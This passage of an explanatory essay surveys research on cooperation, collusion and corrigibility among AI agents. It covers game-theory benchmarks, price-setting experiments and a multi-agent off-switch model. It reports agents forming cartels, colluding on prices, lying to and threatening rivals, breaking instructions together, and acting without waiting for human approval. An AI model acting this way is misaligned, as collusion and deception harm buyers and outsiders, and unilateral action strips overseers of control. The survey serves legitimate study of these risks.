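The Concordia Contest of 2024 applied the same idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams wrote code to guide a small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, through text-based stories. Characters haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, or negotiated an alliance between two villages. Teams could practise on published scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 others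 with new settings and partners.

Agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests their agents had adapted to those particular stories. The model sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the scores are poor evidence about what current models can do.

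### Comparing mechanisms in mixed company

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used newer models to compare mechanisms directly. They had six language models play one another in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. Two of their four games were a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The others were:

- **The traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If not, the player with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Naming 5 together would be good for both, but 4 against 5 earns 6, and 3 against 4 earns 5. Undercutting continues until both name 2.
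- **The trust game.** One player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Investing and sharing gives each player 10. If the second player keeps the proceeds, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. An investor that expects this won't invest, which leaves both with 4.

In the unmodified games, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

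- **Repetition.** After each round, the same players continue with a probability of 80 percent.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, and agents see what their new partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version adds the records of the agents that the partner played.
- **Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator choose its move according to a public plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting.
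- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on binding payments, as in Christoffersen's experiments.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed its own version and the group voted for one.

In theory, each mechanism can support full cooperation. Permanent retaliation, for instance, needs a continuation probability of 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game, all below the 0.8 in the experiment. In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. The table gives average earnings over the four games, scaled so that agents get 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate:

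| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
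| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

These figures measure earnings, not how often a model cooperated. GPT-4o scored below zero without a mechanism because it sometimes cooperated with defectors. The Gemini models scored above 1 under contracts, where one agent's payment adds to another's score.

Agents achieved more than half of the possible gain with regular partners, but a third or less when partners kept changing. Part of the problem started in the first round of the reputation games, before any agent had a record. In that round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected 50 to 100 percent of the time. Their next partners could see those defections, and agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just defected.

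Agents did slightly worse with the fuller record, even though it should have let them excuse a justified refusal, as the standing rule does. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories poorly. Agents in ALIGN cooperated far more with written gossip, though in a simpler game.

The researchers also simulated users who keep switching to models that earn more. All models started with equal shares of the population, and each model's share grew or shrank with its earnings over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, average earnings fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, they rose to at least 0.99, because models that handled the mechanism badly lost share. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation.

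That result is encouraging, but selection could act only on the six models' existing behaviour. Nobody could introduce an agent built to exploit the others, and software enforced every contract. In Chassang's farm economy, where agents could also revise their constitutions, sharing kept declining. Each CoopEval match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one pairing.

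### From four agents to hundreds

Selection had the opposite effect in a study of large groups with no such mechanisms. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The resulting 9,216 programs could play without further calls to the model, so the team could run groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents.

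The agents played 20 rounds and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Besides a public goods game, they played a collective-risk game, in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a common-pool game, in which heavy extraction depletes a shared resource.

Results depended on the model and the game. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies kept welfare fairly high, while GPT's selfish strategies produced nearly the worst possible result. But in the common-pool game, a group of 64 Gemini strategies, all collective, achieved only half the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well in that game at every group size.

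To study selection, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who occasionally copied a peer's choice of model and attitude. If the user's earnings are $\pi_i$ and the peer's are $\pi_j$, both scaled from 0 to 1, the user copies the peer with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

A user with 0.3 who meets a peer with 0.8 therefore switches 62 percent of the time. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this, with welfare scaled from the lowest possible total to the highest:

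| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups protect cooperators because some of these groups contain only cooperators. If half of all users choose a collective agent, a collective agent in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three are also collective. In a group of 64, the chance that the other 63 are all collective is practically zero. Users then have little reason to copy a collective agent, because there are no all-collective groups outperforming the rest.

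The payoffs also change with group size. In this public goods game, a contribution of 1 grows to 2 and is split equally among the group. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss rises from 0.5 to 0.97. Part of the decline therefore comes from a stronger temptation to free-ride. Keeping each member's return per token the same at every group size, for example at Fehr and Gächter's 0.4, could show how much of the decline comes from group size alone.

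### Who is connected to whom

An agent in a large population may deal with only a few others. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) studied 32 reinforcement learners on networks where each played the prisoner's dilemma only with its neighbours. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 0.1 and raised its partner's by 0.5, and each agent saw its partner's previous move.

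Agents cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours and when the average path between two agents was longer. In random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most populations ended with every agent defecting. In networks built around hubs, mutual defection never exceeded 60 percent of games when the average path was longer than three links, but often exceeded 80 percent when the average path was shorter than 2.5 links.

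Sparse networks usually have long paths too, so the effects of sparsity and path length are hard to separate. In one type of network, the researchers rewired links at random while keeping the number of links fixed, and defection still tended to rise as paths got shorter. But rewiring also breaks up clusters of agents that share neighbours, which may matter as much as path length.

In another experiment, agents could choose partners from the whole population, which supported mutual cooperation by narrowing the range of opponents each agent faced. When agents could also see a partner's identity, but only one of its past moves, mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent. Defectors had learned to find the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 percent, and knowing identities no longer made a significant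 difference. Permanent identities, which reputation systems need, may therefore help defectors if other agents see too little of their history to recognise them.

### Sharing a lake

Some groups fail because their members misjudge how much they can take from a shared resource without depleting it. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, all agents choose their catch at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds.

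Five agents can each take 10 fish every round and catch 600 over 12 rounds. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and they empty the lake in the third round with a total catch of 160.

Few models in the original study sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures happened because the models could not reason about the long-term consequences of extraction. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger proprietary models survived more often, so greater ability helped here.

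A newer version gives agents more ways to govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents propose rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. In the hardest setting, fishing alone cannot support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. This may not be a failure to cooperate, since an agent may have good reasons to vote against removing itself or a peer.

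Anthropic saw a shared resource fail much faster when agents had to manage jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, some repeating 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests they submitted.

### Do stronger models free-ride more?

Better reasoning should help agents that would otherwise overfish by mistake. In a one-shot public goods game, however, a selfish agent that reasons correctly will free-ride. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested pairs of related models in such a game, with four players and contributions that doubled before the group shared them. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials:

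| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

Prompting GPT-4o to work through 15 steps of reasoning also cut its cooperation, from 96 to 33 percent. In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. Users choosing between the two models would face a social dilemma, because o1 earns more than GPT-4o when they share a group, but everyone earns less if all users choose o1 than if all choose GPT-4o.

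In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group that allowed rewards and fines and one that didn't. They counted an agent as free-riding if it contributed at most 5 of its 20 tokens. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini free-rode in 69 percent of cases and o1-preview in 51 percent, while the four conventional models never did. Yet o3-mini free-rode 7 percent of the time at low reasoning effort, never at medium effort and 30 percent at high effort, so more reasoning did not steadily reduce cooperation. The conventional models also used far more rewards than punishments, whereas people in a similar experiment punished more than they rewarded.

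Tewolde and colleagues later concluded from CoopEval that reasoning no longer distinguishes models that defect from models that cooperate. In the unmodified games, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their conventional models on text produced by reasoning models.

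This doesn't refute the 2025 results. CoopEval told models to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave them no goal. CoopEval also asked Qwen3 to reason step by step, a kind of prompt that made GPT-4o less cooperative in Li and Shirado's study. If a model already defects almost every time, reasoning can hardly make it defect more. But the prompt can't fully explain the defection, because GPT-4o received the same instructions and still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

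But newer models were better at using mechanisms that made cooperation advantageous. Under mediation, GPT-4o earned 0.24, while GPT-5.2, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Mechanisms therefore seem both more necessary and more effective for more capable models, although all the models CoopEval tested are older than the strongest now available.

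### When every agent is the same

Anthropic found that the similarity between copies of one model can make cooperation collapse, though it might seem to help, since each copy can expect the others to think alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment and doesn't describe what prompted the defection.

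It attributes such failures to low variance. Agents with the same model, software and context tend to make the same choice, so they also make the same mistakes at the same time. The damage depends on how they respond afterwards. Two tit-for-tat players would keep defecting, while two using win-stay, lose-shift would return to cooperating. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

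### Which failures recur

Agents cooperated less well when their partners were unfamiliar or changed in Melting Pot and CoopEval, and probably in the Concordia Contest. These agents ranged from small networks trained from scratch to commercial language models, so the problem is unlikely to come from one training method. Training may still reduce it, as Weis's agents learned to cooperate with other learners because they had practised against a wide variety of opponents.

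Several kinds of agents also had difficulty cooperating in large or densely connected groups. COOPER agents, for example, cooperated less in larger groups and in fully connected networks, which is consistent with Son and colleagues' findings. Selection by earnings favoured defection in CoopEval's unmodified games and in Willis's large groups. In CoopEval, it favoured cooperation only after the researchers added a mechanism that made defection less profitable.

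Rankings of models are much less dependable. GPT-4o was among the most cooperative models in the 2025 experiments, but it earned the least in CoopEval under every mechanism except reputation. Gemini's strategies were the most robust in Willis and colleagues' public goods game and the least robust in large common-pool groups. Prompts can matter more than the choice of model. In the public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated in 68 percent of the situations tested when the prompt specified a collective attitude, and in 8 percent when it specified a selfish one.

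## Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Most experiments on cooperation measure only what the agents in the game earn. By that measure, sellers that stop undercutting one another have solved a social dilemma, even though their customers pay higher prices.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. Economists often use a definition that requires neither secrecy nor an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a pattern of reward and punishment that gives each firm a reason to keep its price above the competitive level. Sellers can only do this if they interact repeatedly, see one another's prices and respond to anyone who undercuts them. Reciprocity depends on the same conditions, so whatever helps agents cooperate will usually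 help sellers collude.

### A price game

Suppose two sellers can each supply a product at a cost of 10. In every round, one buyer wants a single unit and will pay up to 20 for it. The buyer takes the lower price and picks a seller at random if the prices are equal.

If both sellers charge 20, each earns 5 per round on average. A seller that charges slightly less gets the sale and earns almost 10, but its rival can respond by charging 10 in every later round, after which neither earns anything. The high price therefore holds if

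$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \geq 10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \geq 0.5$$

This is the earlier condition for permanent retaliation, with $T = 10$, $R = 5$ and $P = 0$. The sellers' joint gain of 10 per round comes entirely from the buyer, who pays 20 instead of 10. A second buyer willing to pay at most 14 would go without the product, even though it costs only 10 to supply, and nobody would gain from that.

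Collusion is harder with more sellers. Each of $n$ sellers earns $10/n$ at the high price, so $\delta$ must be at least $1 - 1/n$, or 0.8 for five sellers. Collusion is also harder when prices are less visible. If a seller can undercut for two rounds before its rival notices, it earns $10 + 10\delta$, and the minimum $\delta$ for two sellers rises to about 0.71.

### Simple learners

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing algorithms could learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the long-run profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$, which here consists of both sellers' previous prices. After earning profit $\pi$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, the algorithm updates the entry it has just tried:

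$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly new results replace old ones. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They couldn't exchange messages and had no information about demand.

The sellers' profits averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit from perfect collusion. High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, this response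 made the initial price cut unprofitable. The algorithms never learned to retaliate permanently, which the researchers attribute to the accidental price cuts that come with experimenting.

Profits fell close to the competitive level when the algorithms had no memory of past prices. They also fell sharply, to 0.16, when the algorithms gave little weight to the future ($\delta = 0.35$). Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit figure was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

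These algorithms learned slowly, taking about 850,000 rounds on average at a typical setting. The result also depends on the algorithm and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market for identical products, where the cheaper seller gets all the demand. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings ended close to the competitive price.

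### Language models as sellers

Language models need far less practice to collude. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave them the same wholesale prices and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

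When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but gives no prices or profits. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in a competitive market, though that price would be lower. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano's team did, could show whether the agents punished undercutting.

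*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports price levels for sellers that ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and could not see how demand worked. Two agents instructed to maximise long-term profit charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted agents charged about the competitive price. With the same long-term instructions, three agents charged 36 percent more than the competitive price, four charged 11 percent more and five charged 3 percent more. Anthropic's agents colluded in larger groups, perhaps because they were more capable or because some of them could talk in private.

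What an agent sees and how it sets prices can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues compared two designs:

- In one, the model sets a price every round after reading a detailed history that includes its rival's prices. Pairs of these agents could sustain high prices, even for identical products.
- In the other, the model reads a summary of its own profits every 25 rounds and assigns a probability to each possible price, which the seller then uses until the next update. Pairs of these agents moved towards competitive prices, because each failed attempt to charge more led them to favour lower prices.

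The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices. It still shows why an auditor can't judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone.

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory specialised in different products without exchanging messages. Each firm then faced less competition without agreeing on prices with any other.

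In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the model o3 reviewed logs of simulated auctions and scored them for illegal conduct. It gave at least 7 out of 10 to 75 percent of games with Grok 4 and 23 percent with GPT-4o. The ranking is weak evidence because o3 was also one of the models tested, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the behaviour was common across models from several developers.

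### Cartels and shared rewards

Training can make models more likely to collude. According to Anderson, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make models resist adversarial agents. When Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

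That suggests developers can correct such behaviour once they find it. But Anderson doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training or say whether Opus 4.8 became easier for other agents to exploit.

In a 2026 study by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech, pairs of agents that shared a reward came to break their instructions together. This happened in 94 percent of task sequences and 66 percent of all rounds, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*).

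### Why good agents can make a bad group

Testing agents one at a time will not reveal a cartel, since an agent can't form one alone. Other safety properties can fail to carry over from a single agent to a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off.

In their model, each agent can act, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. An agent is individually corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting when every other agent is off. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues imagines two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. The table gives one system's payoff, and the same table applies to the other:

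| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, a system does better by waiting (5) than by acting (4), so each would pass a corrigibility test if tested alone. But if it expects the other to act, it does better by acting (3) than by waiting (2). It is an equilibrium for both systems to wait, and also for both to act without asking anyone.

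The published version has a stronger example, in which acting without permission is the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises. Two agents at the same firm each control an advertising campaign, and a manager oversees both. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 percent of the budget and the second 60 percent.

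When the other agent is off, each agent has a slightly higher expected payoff from waiting (0.49) than from launching its campaign (0.48). When both are active, the first agent sees a risk that the manager will run only the second campaign. Launching then gives it a higher expected payoff than waiting, 0.41 compared with 0.39, even if the second agent waits. Once the second agent expects the first to launch, it also does better by launching, with 0.10 compared with 0.03. Neither agent has the goal of harming the firm, and both would receive the same actual payoff.

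Individual corrigibility does carry over if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. A small departure from this can be enough to break it. Suppose an agent's estimate of its action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how erratic the human's decisions are. The agent waits when

$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

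With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait. If the two actions together bring an extra 0.15, the agent expects its action to be worth 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it no longer waits.

This model has only two agents, which choose at the same time and can't communicate. In the cyber example, communication might help the systems agree to wait, which would give each a payoff of 6 and leave people in control. Better cooperation would help outsiders in that case, whereas it harms them in the price game.

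### What kind of agents to build

Anderson describes the resulting design problem as a tension between coordination failures, conflict and collusion. Developers could respond by making agents more cooperative or more independent, or by giving them some concern for people outside the group.

More cooperative agents should waste less effort on conflicts like the one between the Claude agents with incompatible programming tasks. The experiments with contracts and mediators are evidence that cooperation can raise agents' earnings, but a successful cartel would also have scored well on that measure. Cooperative agents may also defer too readily to their peers, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. Anderson adds that training agents to cooperate while keeping their messages short could make the messages harder for people to monitor.

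The case for independence rests on the fact that sellers need to predict and answer one another. Keppo and colleagues tested this by changing one of two patient sellers at a time:

| The two sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learner that keeps adapting | 8% |
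| Both patient, but with models of different sizes | 21% |

Giving the sellers different aims or data weakened collusion considerably, but using models of different sizes hardly changed prices. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues also cite research on real markets by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted it.

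Diversity among agents does not reliably prevent collusion. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different designs of language-model seller, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less, which could keep both prices above cost. Keeping agents independent can also hinder useful cooperation. Hiding agents' past behaviour makes collusion harder, but it removes the records that reputation depends on. Anderson warns that training agents to compete may make them more exploitative and less willing to accept correction.

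Agents that care about outsiders could in principle cooperate when it is harmless and refuse when it isn't. In the price game, suppose each seller adds the buyer's gain, multiplied by a weight $w$, to its own profit. The buyer gains 10 at the competitive price and nothing at the high price, so a price war is now worth $10w$ per round to each seller. The high price holds only if

$$\delta \geq \frac{1}{2(1-w)}$$

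At $w = 0.25$, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At $w = 0.5$ or above, no seller that discounts the future will keep the high price.

This works only if the seller cares more about the buyer than about its rival. If it weights both equally, the threshold returns to 0.5 for any $w$ below 1. The high price moves money from the buyer to the two sellers without changing the total, so an agent that cares equally about everyone else has no extra reason to compete. A designer therefore has to decide whose losses count. A rival that loses a sale to a lower price is also an outsider to that sale, but protecting it from competition would hurt buyers.

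Telling agents that collusion harms others may not stop them from colluding. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language-model agents secret ways to collude in a game of deception and in a version of Cleanup. The agents accepted when colluding gave them an advantage, even though the researchers had described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. Explicit instructions may work better. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to prompts telling it to avoid collusion. Written goals can also weaken over time, as the commitments to share beer with humans did in Chassang's farm economy.

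A company has little reason to adopt such goals or instructions voluntarily, because its customers would receive most of the benefit. Regulators could require them, but they would have trouble checking what an agent gives weight to. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should examine prices and conduct instead, as they already do with human executives, whose reasoning is no easier to verify.
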